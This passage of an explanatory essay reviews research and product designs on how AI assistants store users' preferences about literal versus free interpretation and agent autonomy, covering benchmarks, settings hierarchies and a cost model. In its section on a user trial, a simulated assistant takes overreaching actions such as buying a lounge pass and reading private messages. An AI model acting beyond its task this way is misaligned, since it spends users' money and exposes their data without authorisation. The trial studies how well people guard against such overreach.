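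### Approving more and interrupting more

Claude Code's usage records are more direct evidence of what people let an assistant do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) followed people who had opened accounts after 19 September 2025. The share of sessions with full automatic approval rose from about 20% for new users to over 40% by a user's 750th session, according to Cosmic, a software company that summarised the study. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns to about 9%, according to a copy of the study on The Greek Courier, a blog.

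The same people seemed to want both more freedom for the agent and more control over it, probably because they had changed how they supervise. Someone who reviews every action can refuse a bad one, so she has little need to interrupt. Once she turns on automatic approval, interrupting becomes her main way to stop the agent. A program that treated approvals as a wish for freedom and interruptions as a wish for literalness would draw opposite conclusions from the same person's records. The records also don't show why she interrupted. She may have seen the agent overreach, remembered something she had left out, or changed her mind.

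Task complexity also mattered. On the most complex goals, Claude stopped to ask a question in 16.4% of turns, and users interrupted it in 7.1%. These averages are separate from those for experience, so they can't show whether the people who interrupt most on hard tasks also interrupt most on easy ones.

The rise in automatic approval may also partly reflect which users stayed. Anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published the study in February 2026 had averaged about five a day or more, and people who disliked the agent had presumably left long before. The default setting may have contributed too. Claude Code then required manual approval of each action unless the user changed the setting, and Anthropic acknowledged that part of the shift may reflect users adjusting the product to a preference for independence. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on several plans,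 so a person who never opens the settings could suddenly appear far more trusting in the records.

### A separate ranking for every user

Chatbot Arena is a website where people submit a request, see answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. It normally combines the votes into one ranking. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) computed a separate ranking for each of the 115 users who had voted at least 25 times, and compared it with the overall ranking. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings, which change a little after every vote, and 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model, which finds the set of strengths that best explains all of a user's votes at once. They conclude that a single ranking fails most users.

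Individual users' tastes may differ from the crowd's, but these numbers are weak evidence for it. The average user submitted 59 distinct requests, and there were 20 models. If the votes were spread evenly, each model took part in about six comparisons per user, so a user's ranking is mostly luck. Suppose a second batch of votes from the same person would reproduce her ranking with a correlation of only 0.2. Then even a user whose taste matched the crowd's perfectly would have an expected correlation of about 0.45 (the square root of 0.2) with the overall ranking, which is close to the Elo result. The small number of votes could also explain the gap between the two methods, because Elo starts every model at the same score and moves slowly, while Bradley-Terry can give extreme strengths when there are few votes.

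Gârbacea and colleagues give a confidence interval for the average over the 115 users, not for each user. To check whether a single user's ranking is more than noise, one would split that user's votes in half and see whether the halves agree, much as Hönekopp had his judges rate the same faces twice.

They also tried to predict each user's ranking from the topics she asked about and her writing style. Compared with giving everyone the average ranking, this reduced the prediction error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley-Terry. These gains are probably overstated, because the same 18 users were used both to choose the prediction model and to test it.

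### People choose their own tasks

If topics do help to predict which models a person prefers, the person's ranking may reflect their work more than their taste. One of the Arena users asked mostly about history and government. That user ranked the models on how well they answer such questions, and someone else with the same questions might have ranked them the same way.

The invented users from the first table, Ana and Ben, show how this can mislead. Ana wants a latitude of 1 for production code and 4 for brainstorming, and Ben wants 2 and 5, so Ana is a point more literal on both. Suppose that nine out of ten of Ana's requests are for brainstorming, and nine out of ten of Ben's are for code. Perfect records of what each wanted would then average 3.7 for Ana and 2.3 for Ben. An assistant that stored these averages would interpret Ana's requests much more freely than Ben's, though she wants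 a more literal reading than he does on both tasks.

Sorting the records by task can separate a user's preference from the task's influence only if the same person appears under several tasks, which is uncommon in the large datasets. The 400,000 sessions in Anthropic's analysis of expertise came from about 235,000 people, an average of 1.7 sessions each.

In that analysis, Claude rated how expert each user seemed at the task on five levels. A typical prompt from a novice led Claude to take about 5 actions, and one from an expert about 12, an increase of about 24% per level. When Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, task value, month, occupation and model family, the difference fell to 9% per level. So more than half of the apparent effect of expertise came from what people were working on, when, in which job and with which model. Anthropic says it has only partly addressed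 the concern that experts pick different tasks.

In that study, expertise depends on both the person and the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An assistant that had stored this engineer as an "expert" would be wrong in that case. If it also gave experts more latitude, it would do so when the engineer is least able to catch a mistake.

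Even records sorted by type of task don't show which work users chose to do themselves. Ana may bring the assistant only code that is easy to check and write the risky parts herself, while Ben brings everything. Both sets of requests would be labeled "production code", and Ana would seem relaxed about production code in general.

### People adapt to the assistant they have

In *When Both Sides Adapt*, Hannah Li (2026) describes how an assistant's behavior changes the requests people make of it. In her invented example, 100 people ask each of two models to draft a routine email about moving a meeting. Both models produce a usable draft 90% of the time, but the first model's drafts are usually generic and the second's are usually excellent. People who get an excellent draft come back with a harder request, such as a message about a sensitive problem in their team. People who get a generic draft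 ask for another routine email, and people who get a useless one leave.

In the second round, the first model receives 80 routine requests and 10 difficult ones, while the second receives 10 routine and 80 difficult. The second model is just as good at routine emails and much better at difficult ones (70% usable against 30%), but its overall success rate in that round is 72.2%, against 83.3% for the first. The better model looks worse in the records alone because people came to trust it with harder work.

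The same thing could happen with latitude. Suppose an assistant reads Ruth's requests too freely, and she responds by spelling out every limit. She gets what she wants and has nothing to correct, so from the records it looks as if the assistant's current setting suits her. Or she stops giving it the invoice code, and the records show only a month of brainstorming, in which she seems happy with any amount of freedom. Li describes a related problem in experiments, where people who have learned not to ask for something may not find out that a new model does it well, so the improvement doesn't show at first.

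Zhu and colleagues found signs of this kind of adjustment in 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 when it became available on the site. Their phrasing had settled by the end of their time with GPT-3.5, but in their first sessions with GPT-4 it moved well away from the old pattern, by roughly as much as a beginner's phrasing varies. So a habit that had looked personal depended partly on the model.

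If the assistant also adapts to the user, small accidents can grow. In Li's simplified model, this depends on how strongly people react to the assistant multiplied by how strongly it reacts to them. If the product is below one, early accidents fade and a longer experiment gives a steadier result. If it is above one, the variance grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Two people with the same wishes could then end up with quite different settings because one happened to get a bad answer on the first day.

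A company could avoid part of the problem by randomly varying how freely the assistant interprets each request, for the same person and the same kind of work, and recording which results the person kept. People could not then learn one fixed behavior and adjust their requests to it. They could still react to the last bad surprise, though, and the experiment would not cover the requests they had already stopped making.

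## Tests of assistants that remember preferences

Usage records show how people behave with the assistants they already have, but not whether an assistant that had learned a person's preferences would apply each one in the right place. Researchers test this with benchmarks that give a language model a record of one person's conversations or stored preferences, add a new request, and check whether the answer uses a preference where it applies and leaves it out elsewhere. These benchmarks measure how well the model judges context. Unlike the surveys, they can't measure how much people's preferences vary from task to task, because the researchers decide that when they write the histories.

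### Finding the preference that applies

The 756 histories in CUPID, the benchmark by Kim and colleagues, come from 252 invented people. A language model gave each person eight important contexts in their life, such as a colleague, a tool or a regular event, and a preference tied to each. Marco, an invented cartographer in Barcelona, wants formal documents with numbered sections for an environmental agency and informal bullet points for a technology hub. Every person has at least two contexts with opposite preferences.

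The conversations reveal these preferences only indirectly. A simulated user mentions the context in the first request, scores each reply from 1 to 10 against the hidden preference, and complains about its faults until one scores 10. The model under test reads eight such conversations, then receives a new request from a context that has come up before and must infer what the user will want.

All ten models did badly. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, recovered 65% of what the person wanted, and only 49% of what it inferred was correct. When Kim and colleagues showed the models only the conversations that shared the relevant preference, a score combining the two measures rose by 18 to 30 points for every model, so much of the difficulty lay in telling which earlier conversations mattered. The researchers also read 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers and found that 86% took the preference from the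 wrong context. Llama 3.1 405B made that mistake in 40% of its worst answers and more often guessed from the wording of the request alone.

Adding conversations from the context with the opposite preference lowered the combined score by only about 2 points, averaged over the ten models. The models scored best on histories in which the person had changed their mind. In those histories the relevant conversations tend to come late, and the models relied heavily on the most recent conversations. An assistant that did the same would interpret Ana's request for launch ideas based on the production code she had just been working on.

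Across the ten models, the average score for inferring a preference correlated at 0.764 with the average score for writing an answer that satisfied it. With only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.26 to 0.94. The correlation also compares model averages, so it doesn't show that a given answer fails because the model inferred the preference wrongly. Kim and colleagues have better evidence for that. When they told the models the true preference, the answers scored 7.4 to 9.7 out of 10, compared with 4.8 to 7.7 when the models had to infer it from the full history.

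Having the models first condense each conversation into a note, as an assistant's memory might, did little to solve the problem. The weakest model gained 13 points, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost between 2 and 3. Most of the gains came from recovering more of the preference, and the models still included too much from other contexts.

*Beyond Static Profiles* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces S2Pref, a much larger dataset that separates stable preferences from situational ones. It describes 10,000 invented people, each with five preferences that hold everywhere and five that reverse with the situation. One of them, Lin Wei, likes the outdoors in general but wants adventurous trips with friends and safer ones with family. Each preference emerges in its own conversation, usually with friends, relatives or colleagues, and the dataset has about 150,000 conversations in all.

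In the first task, the request made the situation clear, and the model had to satisfy both the stable preferences and the right situational one. The five large models scored between 3.7 and 4.2 out of 5 and did slightly worse when the history included situational preferences unrelated to the request. The third task measured how much of a conversation a model needed to identify a situational preference. The large models needed six or seven turns of conversations that averaged between ten and eleven, and about half of those turns were directly relevant to the preference.

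The second task is the most relevant to latitude. In it, the user makes a vague request. For example, someone who cooks simply for herself and elaborately for guests asks "What should I make?" for tonight's meal. A model gets 5 points for asking which situation applies, 4 for stating an assumption, and 3 for picking one without saying so. The best model asked in 12% of cases, and in 7% when it had the longer history. Depending on the model, 69% to 87% of responses picked one without saying so.

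The scoring always treats asking a question as the best reply, though some people who want a dinner suggestion would rather the assistant guessed. A silent guess matters more when the request is to change invoice code, and most of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed wanted an agent to pause in such cases.

The rankings of models deserve less weight than these totals, because GLM-4.6 wrote the preferences and conversations, graded the answers, and ranked first. Gao and colleagues had a second model re-grade 1,000 answers, and the two graders agreed to within a point about 90% of the time. They report that agreement only for all models together, so it is unclear whether GLM-4.6 graded its own answers more leniently.

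### Using a preference where it does not belong

One failure that Gao and colleagues describe is a simple case of over-application. A clinic worker normally plays basketball at weekends but prefers something quiet when tired. He says he is "wiped out" and asks how to answer an invitation to play. The model tells him to go and treats his tiredness as a reason to exercise.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured this fault in *BenchPreS*. They wrote ten user profiles, each with about 150 stored items, including five preferences about how the assistant should write, such as a humorous tone, emojis or a nickname. Ten models then wrote messages for 39 combinations of recipient and purpose, such as a loan application to a bank officer. Three of the researchers decided which preferences belonged in each message and kept only the cases on which all three agreed. They judged, for example, that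 a letter to a tax official could include bold type but not jokes.

Every model could list the stored preferences perfectly when asked, so forgetting doesn't explain the results. The table shows four of the largest models.

| Model | Applied a preference that belonged | Applied one that did not | The same, when told to be selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 86% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88% | 61% | 41% |
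| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 88% | 53% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 41% | 22% |

On average, 3.3 of the five preferences did not belong in a given message. Gemini 3 Pro therefore put about three misplaced preferences into a typical message, and GPT-5.2 between one and two. One model opened a loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!", and another message, to an insurance agent, was signed "Rambo". These results are the clearest measurement so far of what goes wrong when an assistant stores a person's preferences without recording where they apply. A per-user setting that applied every preference to every message would do even worse than Gemini.

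A judge model rated how well each message achieved its purpose. Gemini's average fell from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 5 when its memory included the preferences, and Claude's fell by about half a point. DeepSeek's and GPT-5.2's did not fall, although both often used preferences that didn't belong. Either some misplaced preferences are harmless, or a judge that rates only whether a message achieves its purpose can miss them.

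Yoon and colleagues' comparison of ten models only weakly supports their conclusion that models which follow preferences better also misapply them more. The two rates correlate at about 0.49 across all ten models, but at about 0.07 without Mistral 7B, a small model that had the lowest rate on both measures. Six models applied between 86% and 89% of the preferences they should have, while their misapplication rates ranged from 41% to 86%. So an assistant can follow preferences well without misapplying nearly all the others.

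Yoon and colleagues' comparisons within a single model are better evidence for their conclusion. When they switched on step-by-step reasoning in two model families, the models applied more of the suitable preferences but also more of the unsuitable ones. In one failed case, the model used the stored preferences as a checklist while reasoning. Reasoning helped when the researchers also instructed the model to leave out unsuitable preferences. With that instruction, the version of Qwen3 that reasons did better on both measures than the version that doesn't.

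That instruction alone substantially reduced misapplication (last column of the table) and lowered appropriate use by at most four points. The four models still applied between 13% and 41% of the preferences that didn't belong, in cases where three people had independently agreed on the answer.

Newer models have the same problem. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 1,227 pairs of situations. Each pair has the same stored preference and request but different circumstances. For example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. In one situation he can afford it, and in the other he has only enough credit left for the self-service urn. The models chose from four prepared replies. For seven of the eight, the share of choices that followed the preference was 51 to 65 percentage points higher when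 following it suited the situation than when it didn't.

When the models wrote their own answers, they used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs. Both answers suited their situations in only 4% to 18% of pairs. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both coffee situations when it picked from a list of replies. But when it wrote its own, it told the user with little credit to skip the urn and go to another shop later.

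The percentages for written answers leave out pairs in which a model hedged, for example with "this if you're alone, that if you have company". They also count answers that relied on the preference only implicitly, so the strict rate is probably lower. Even so, the gap between choosing a prepared reply and writing one is wide. Lu and colleagues' stricter prompt, which distinguished whether a preference is true from whether it applies, cut Claude Opus 5's wrong choices among the prepared replies from 11.5% to 3.6%, but the models still used the preference in both situations when they wrote freely.

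A prompt worked better in the tests by Yoon and colleagues, perhaps because nearly everyone knows not to joke in a letter to a court. An assistant can't learn from any such convention that a coffee drinker is short of credit, or that a developer wants a literal reading today because a customer is waiting. *PairPref* covers eight kinds of circumstance, including time limits and the user's physical and emotional state, which the variance model counts as occasion effects. How freely to interpret a request depends more on circumstances like these than on etiquette, so a general instruction to be selective may help less with interpretation than it did with jokes.

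How an assistant stores what it knows about a user also seems to matter. *OP-Bench* (2026), another test of over-application, reports that models scored 26% to 61% lower with various memory systems than without any memory. Some drop is unavoidable, because a model that remembers nothing has little to over-apply. But systems that built a profile of the user did worse than a simple one that looked up relevant passages from past conversations. With GPT-4o-mini, scores dropped 51% with one of the profile systems and 33% with the simple one. A profile keeps the preference but is more likely to lose the situation in which the user expressed it.

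Assistants can also apply a preference partially. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) lets models ignore a stored preference, let it support the answer, or let it dominate. For a preference about latitude, the middle option could mean carrying out Ruth's "tidy up" literally and mentioning a possible redesign in one sentence at the end.

### An assistant trained on simulated people

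In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for everyday devices that offers help without being asked. They sort preferences about such help into five categories: when to interrupt, which areas of life to prioritise, how much autonomy the assistant has, how it communicates, and how it adapts to its surroundings. They train it in two stages, which resemble two of the stored values in the variance model.

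In the first stage, GPT-4.1 simulated 1,000 people, each with a week of activities, and their reactions to offers of help. Xuan and colleagues used the resulting examples, about 100,000 in all, to train a small model to recognise which categories matter during a given activity and respond accordingly. The trained model works much like a shared task default, because it initially behaves the same way for any two users in the same situation, apart from what it can infer from a short profile.

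The second stage adjusts the assistant to one person without retraining it. When a user rejects an offer and explains what would have been better, the system compares the model's internal activity (the long lists of numbers that it computes as it processes text) for the rejected offer and for the explanation. The difference gives a direction, and the system adds some of it to the model's internal activity whenever it writes a later response:

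adjusted activity = original activity + sum over the five categories of (strength × direction).

The strength grows when the user complains about a category and fades when the complaints stop. The system keeps one strength and one set of directions per category for each user, whatever the activity. If Ruth rejects an offer to rewrite her invoice code and writes "ask me first", the autonomy adjustment also applies when she wants launch ideas. Even "adaptation to surroundings" is a single adjustment per person. So the system has a user effect and a shared task effect but cannot store a pair effect, although the internal adjustments may not combine as neatly as the effects in the variance model.

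In simulation, most of the improvement came from the first stage, which raised the share of moments at which the assistant correctly spoke up or stayed silent from 14% to 82%. In activities that the training had not covered, personal adjustment added another 10 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from slightly below zero to 20 points, and the simulated users' ratings of the interactions did not improve. The same language model simulated all 1,000 people and may have made them more alike than real people are, so these results may not show that shared defaults are nearly enough. The results also depended on which model simulated the users. The assistant's timing was correct 88% of the time with GPT-4.1, 55% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 40% with Llama 3.1 70B.

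Xuan and colleagues also tested the assistant on 34 people. Participants preferred the personalised response to the ordinary one in 62% of comparisons, but the system had personalised it for an invented person, so this doesn't show that the assistant learned what the participants wanted. In a second part, each participant had ten interactions with a fixed assistant, one that adjusted to their feedback, or one that alternated. The adjusting assistant received the highest average ratings for trust, comfort and satisfaction. With roughly eleven people per group, Xuan and colleagues treat these differences as descriptive. Each session lasted only about an hour, which is too short to show whether an adjustment learned in one activity causes problems in another.

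### How little of this concerns latitude

None of these projects has a category for interpretive latitude, and only one covers initiative or autonomy.

| Project | What the stored preferences are about | Categories on latitude | Categories on initiative or autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 16 types, such as tone, format, depth and accuracy | 0 | 0 |
| Gao and colleagues | topics such as cooking, relationships and careers | 0 | 0 |
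| Yoon and colleagues | role, style, tone, emojis and similar markers, nickname | 0 | 0 |
| Lu and colleagues | food, film, activities, goods, routines, social life | 0 | 0 |
| Xuan and colleagues | five categories of unprompted help | 0 | 2 (timing and autonomy) |

A few test items may touch on latitude, but nobody has measured it separately. One likely reason is that a judge can see an emoji in a letter, while deciding whether an edit went beyond "tidy up this function" means interpreting what the request covered.

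The misapplication rates therefore can't simply be carried over to a preference for literal or free interpretation. They varied by type of preference even within the study by Yoon and colleagues. GPT-5.2 usually left out an unsuitable role or style, but all the models with results broken down by type often kept nicknames and emojis. Yoon and colleagues suggest that models treat such surface preferences as plain instructions. "Do exactly what I say" is also easy to read as a plain instruction, so models might be especially likely to over-apply a stored preference for literalness, though no one has tested this.

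A benchmark that gives every misapplied preference the same weight would also hide how much worse an unwanted rewrite of Ruth's invoice code is than a dull list of launch ideas.

### Histories with the answer built in

The obvious objection to this evidence is that the researchers designed the histories so that preferences vary with the situation. Kim and colleagues instructed a language model to give every invented person two contexts with opposite preferences. Gao and colleagues gave everyone equal numbers of situational and stable preferences, and every pair in *PairPref* includes a situation in which the preference should not apply. An assistant with one setting per user has to fail such tests, but it might serve most real people well if they wanted the same thing in every situation.

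Human checks don't remove this problem. Annotators confirmed that CUPID's conversations express the intended preferences and rated the requests 4.1 out of 5 for realism. This shows that the requests are believable, but not how many people have such preferences. No one asked real users whether the assistant had misapplied their preferences, and some people might like to sign a letter to their insurer "Rambo".

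Still, the failures are real, because the models had the information they needed. In CUPID they had read conversations from the right context but drew on the wrong ones, and in *PairPref* the circumstances were in the prompt. The benchmarks therefore support the claim that when a person's preference does depend on context, current assistants often fail to respect that. The surveys give some reason to think that this matters for real people, since developers' and drivers' answers varied a lot from task to task even after the averages were taken out. The results of Yoon and colleagues depend least on invented tastes, because widely shared conventions determine what belongs in a letter to a court.

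Kim and colleagues also checked whether their results depended on which model had written the histories. They generated smaller sets with three different models, which ranked in the same order on every set. Basing the histories on real behaviour is a stronger remedy. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) draws on anonymised records of what people engaged with online, at a scale of millions, and also tests over-personalisation and unprompted help. These records make the histories more realistic, but we can learn little from someone's clicks about how they want a request interpreted.

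CUPID also draws every new request from a context the model has already seen, so remembering the context is always enough. It therefore doesn't test new contexts, where a per-user setting should be most useful. A fair comparison of storage schemes would include many requests of a kind the person has never made, and some invented users whose preferences never change.

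## What settings per user, per project and per task cost

Companies have had to decide where to keep a preference without a fair comparison of the options. Their products set it in five ways: one value for the whole account, a value for each project or folder, a mode that the user picks for a task, an inference from each request, and a question to the user. A stored value takes up nobody's time until it is wrong, whereas picking a mode or answering a question takes a few seconds on every task. The settings below either control autonomy or hold free text in which people can describe how the assistant should read their requests, so none of them controls interpretive latitude alone.

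### Five places to keep a preference

ChatGPT's custom instructions are an account-wide setting that applies immediately to all chats, including existing ones, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*. The limit is 1,500 characters on the free and Go plans and 5,000 on other plans, which is enough for a rule such as "take me literally when the result is hard to undo" as well as a plain "do exactly what I say".

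ChatGPT users can also group related chats and files into a project with its own instructions. According to OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT*, these apply only inside the project and override the account-wide ones there. In a shared project, ChatGPT ignores each member's own instructions, and anyone with edit access can change the project's. If Ruth and Karim share a project for the launch, the same setting for literal or free interpretation applies to both of them.

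Claude Code has a longer chain. Anthropic documents five levels where users can set the same option, and the program uses the value from the highest level that sets it. These levels closely match the storage schemes in the variance model.

| Level, highest first | Whom it covers | Comparable storage scheme |
|---|---|---|
| managed settings | everyone in the organisation, in every project | one value for everybody |
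| command line | one session | an override for the occasion |
| local project settings | one person in one project | a pair setting, with the project in place of the task |
| shared project settings | everyone working on the project | a shared default for the project |
| user settings | one person in every project | a per-user setting |

Except for the organisation's settings, narrower settings override broader ones. In Anthropic's example, a user turns off the one-line tips that appear while Claude works, but her team's shared file turns them on. She then sees tips only in that project, and can turn them off there by adding an entry to her own local file.

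The value that takes precedence usually replaces the others completely, which discards information. Suppose Ana generally wants half a point less latitude than other people, and her team's default is 4. The additive model would give her 3.5, but replacement gives her 4. In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, differences between people accounted for 28% of the variance and differences between activities for 2%. If project defaults are no more informative than those activity averages, replacing a personal value with a shared one will usually make the setting worse. A team may still want the shared value to override personal ones, for example so that everyone works under the same safeguards.

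A mode is a setting that the user picks for the work at hand. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent stops before most edits and commands. In plan mode, it explores the code and proposes changes without making them. In auto mode, a second model reviews its actions in the user's place. Users switch modes with a key combination. According to Anthropic, a mode chosen at startup overrides the settings files, which override the built-in default.

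OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has approval policies that a user can set for a single run, save as a named profile, or change during a session. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends starting by letting Codex edit files without asking if the folder is under version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files, and starting with read-only access otherwise. The default therefore depends on whether changes are easy to undo, which Codex can check itself.

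Companies also use the system prompt, their standing instructions to the model, to tell it how to infer how much latitude a request gives it. *Codex CLI vs Claude Code on autonomy*, a comparison by the software company nilenso, quotes system prompts from around the time of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI told Codex to assume that the user wanted code changed unless they were asking a question, requesting a plan or brainstorming. Codex was to do exactly what the user asked "with surgical precision" in existing code, but could be ambitious in brand-new work. Anthropic told Claude Code to make only changes that the user had requested or that were clearly necessary.

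These instructions come closer to setting latitude than any permission setting does, and they work as shared task defaults. Codex's instructions would give Ruth a literal reading of "tidy up this function" and a free reading of "give me ideas for the launch", without using any information about her. They would give Karim the same readings, but he wants the opposite.

The fifth place is the user's head, so the assistant has to ask. According to nilenso, Claude Code has a tool for this, and its prompt encourages the model to use it when instructions are ambiguous. An answer normally applies only to the case at hand. But if the user answers a request to run a command with "don't ask again", Claude Code saves the approval in the user's local project settings and applies it to the whole project from then on.

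### When choosing for each task pays

Suppose that an account-wide value is wrong on a share q of a person's tasks, that a wrong reading takes R seconds to repair, and that choosing a mode takes C seconds. Keeping the account-wide value costs q × R per task on average, while choosing every time costs C. Choosing pays when

q × R > C, or q > C / R.

If choosing a setting takes 5 seconds and repairing a wrong interpretation takes 3 minutes, C / R is 5/180, or about 3%. Choosing for each task then saves time if the account-wide value is wrong on more than about one task in 36.

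By this rule, nearly everyone should choose a setting rather than rely on the account-wide value. For the drivers surveyed by Zepf and colleagues, a per-user setting would typically be off by 1.1 levels of autonomy. If the misses follow a bell curve, about a third of them are a full level or more. Some of that is noise in the ratings, and people would tolerate many of these misses without correcting anything. Even so, the account-wide value would be better only if the real share were less than a tenth of that estimate.

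The repair cost, R, should include only what a better choice would have saved. Similarly, when Zhou and colleagues schedule checks on an agent, they ignore the time a user needs to explain a correction, because she has to explain it no matter when the error turns up. If Ruth would have read through the changed function anyway, her reading time isn't part of R. People can also limit R themselves. In two trials of Zhou and colleagues' preliminary study, participants found minor errors in a document and fixed them by hand instead of having the agent redo the work.

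The user writes a project's instructions once, and if that takes S seconds, they recover the time after S / (q × R) tasks. If the writing takes two minutes and the account-wide value is wrong on 10% of the project's tasks, that is seven tasks. The calculation assumes that the project value is right wherever the account-wide one was wrong, which is doubtful when a project mixes kinds of work. Ruth's launch project might include both a search for ideas and a contract with the venue, and she probably would not want the contract read freely.

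An override in the request takes effort only when the person needs it. Claude Code users can put a single request into plan mode by adding a short prefix, and anybody can write "change nothing else" in any assistant. Adding a few words is nearly always less work than repairing the result, but the person must foresee the misreading.

### Forgetting to switch, and acting in the wrong mode

The break-even rule assumes that people who can choose a mode remember to do so and know which mode they are in. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how airline pilots work with cockpit automation, and in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995) they argued that having more modes to choose from gives pilots more to do. Pilots have to know what each mode does, pick the right one, and keep track of which is active. A mode error is an action that would have been right in a different mode.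 Sarter and Woods pointed out that newer automation can also change modes without a direct instruction, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude, so a pilot can be wrong about the mode without having touched anything.

Claude Code has several transitions of this kind. When the user approves a plan, the session leaves plan mode and enters the mode named in the option they picked. If that is auto mode, the next request also runs in auto mode, even if it concerns something more delicate. According to Anthropic, auto mode falls back to manual approval after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. A session that should start in auto mode starts in manual if auto mode isn't available.

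The controls also make slips possible. The key combination that cycles through the modes also approves a plan if the approval prompt is open. Users who have enabled the mode that skips permission checks pass through it on the way to auto mode. A status bar shows which mode is active, but it helps only users who look at it, and pilots made mode errors even though they had mode displays.

One mode can also affect two preferences at once. Anthropic states that auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. A developer who wants more autonomy for Claude, so that it interrupts her less about safe commands, therefore also gives it more latitude to guess what she meant. Anthropic offers a separate style setting for people who want a more proactive agent that still asks for permission.

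We can add both kinds of failure to the rule. Suppose a person forgets a share m of the switches she needs, and that on a share s of her other tasks she works in an unsuitable mode left over from earlier. Choosing pays when

(1 − m) × q − s × (1 − q) > C / R.

If she forgets 30% of the switches and has the wrong mode on 2% of the other tasks, the threshold rises from 3% to about 7%. If she forgets half and has the wrong mode on 5%, it rises to about 14%. The two failures may also differ in severity, since a free mode left on during invoice work does more damage than a literal one left on during brainstorming.

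### How often people change settings

Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users who wanted a model that reasons at length generally had to choose it from a menu. GPT-5 began making that choice automatically in August 2025. Days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the share of free users using reasoning models each day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. The increase suggests that many people who could have used a reasoning model never picked one. The low starting figures don't prove that these people neglected a useful setting, because many questions need no long reasoning, and the launch replaced the models as well as the menu.

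Claude Code's users look quite different. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

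Developers are used to editing settings, which explains part of the contrast. The settings also differ in what prompts people to change them. Someone who has answered the same permission request thirty times has a reason to get rid of it and a button for doing so. Nothing similar prompts people to change a latitude setting, because an assistant that reads a request too freely doesn't open a dialog about its reading. I would be surprised, and the designers probably would be too, if people used a latitude setting they had to find for themselves as much as they use permission rules.

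Most of the changes developers made also reduced interruptions. Anthropic notes that many of the rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. A stored rule like this reflects what annoyed the person, which may be a poor guide to how much freedom she wants the agent to have.

### A trial of rules written in advance

A product can ask everyone to write rules before the work starts, instead of waiting for people to find a setting. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 US adults from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions, such as sorting email, booking a ride to the airport and planning a budget. The tasks required 11 of the actions. The other 7, which included buying a $25 lounge pass and reading the user's private messages, went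 beyond the tasks.

One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions that a language model passed on, which included all 7 that overreached. A third group wrote a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. In terms of the storage schemes, these rules are pair settings that people state themselves.

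| | Approve each action | Automatic review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| time spent, in seconds | 142 | 120 | 129 |
| overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| overreach approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The rules reduced the number of prompts to 0.605 times the number in the group that approved each action, but people with rules were worse at blocking overreach. Their odds of blocking an overreaching action were 0.349 times those of the group that approved each action and 0.464 times those of the group with automatic review. Their blocking rates were 20.1 and 14.5 percentage points lower, respectively. Only the difference from the group that approved each action remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups completed nearly all the required actions.

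The rules also did not bring the outcome closer to what people had said they wanted. Before the simulated day, everyone had judged two examples of each kind of action. Agreement with those judgments was 3.3 points lower with rules than with automatic review, and the 95% interval (−10.8 to 4.2) includes zero. The groups reported feeling equally in control, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the weaker protection.

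Participants left most decisions until an action came up, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 35 participants, 16 chose it for all four kinds. The 7 overreaching actions then appeared as prompts, and people approved two thirds of those they saw. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a person's explicit approval. Yan can't say why people with rules approved more. The groups also saw different sets of prompts, because an "allow" or "never" rule removed some.

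The four kinds of action may have been too broad for anyone to commit to. In 66 of 140 cases, a participant gave different answers to the two examples of the same kind, and 53 of those cases became "ask" rules. The problem of how finely to divide tasks therefore arises even with categories as plain as "delete something". Breadth doesn't fully explain the "ask" rules, though. Every private-data action in the simulated day was overreach, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask" over "never", not knowing in advance which actions would come up.

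The trial was limited in that nobody's own money or messages were at stake, and the whole session, including the questionnaires, took about 11 minutes on average. An action counted as overreach if the task didn't require it, so some participants may have sincerely wanted the lounge pass. Yan also assigned later recruits only to the group with rules, but the gap was slightly larger among the 94 people recruited before that change.

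The times in the table help check the five seconds assumed in the break-even rule. People who approved each action spent about 8 seconds per decision, and those with automatic review spent about 12. At these speeds and with a three-minute repair, choosing would save time when the account-wide value is wrong on more than 4% to 7% of tasks, even if nobody forgets anything. Writing the rules also took time. Seven fewer prompts at 8 seconds each should have saved nearly a minute, but the group with rules finished only 13 seconds sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Yan expects the savings to add up over longer use, since people write the rules only once.

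### Guessing and asking

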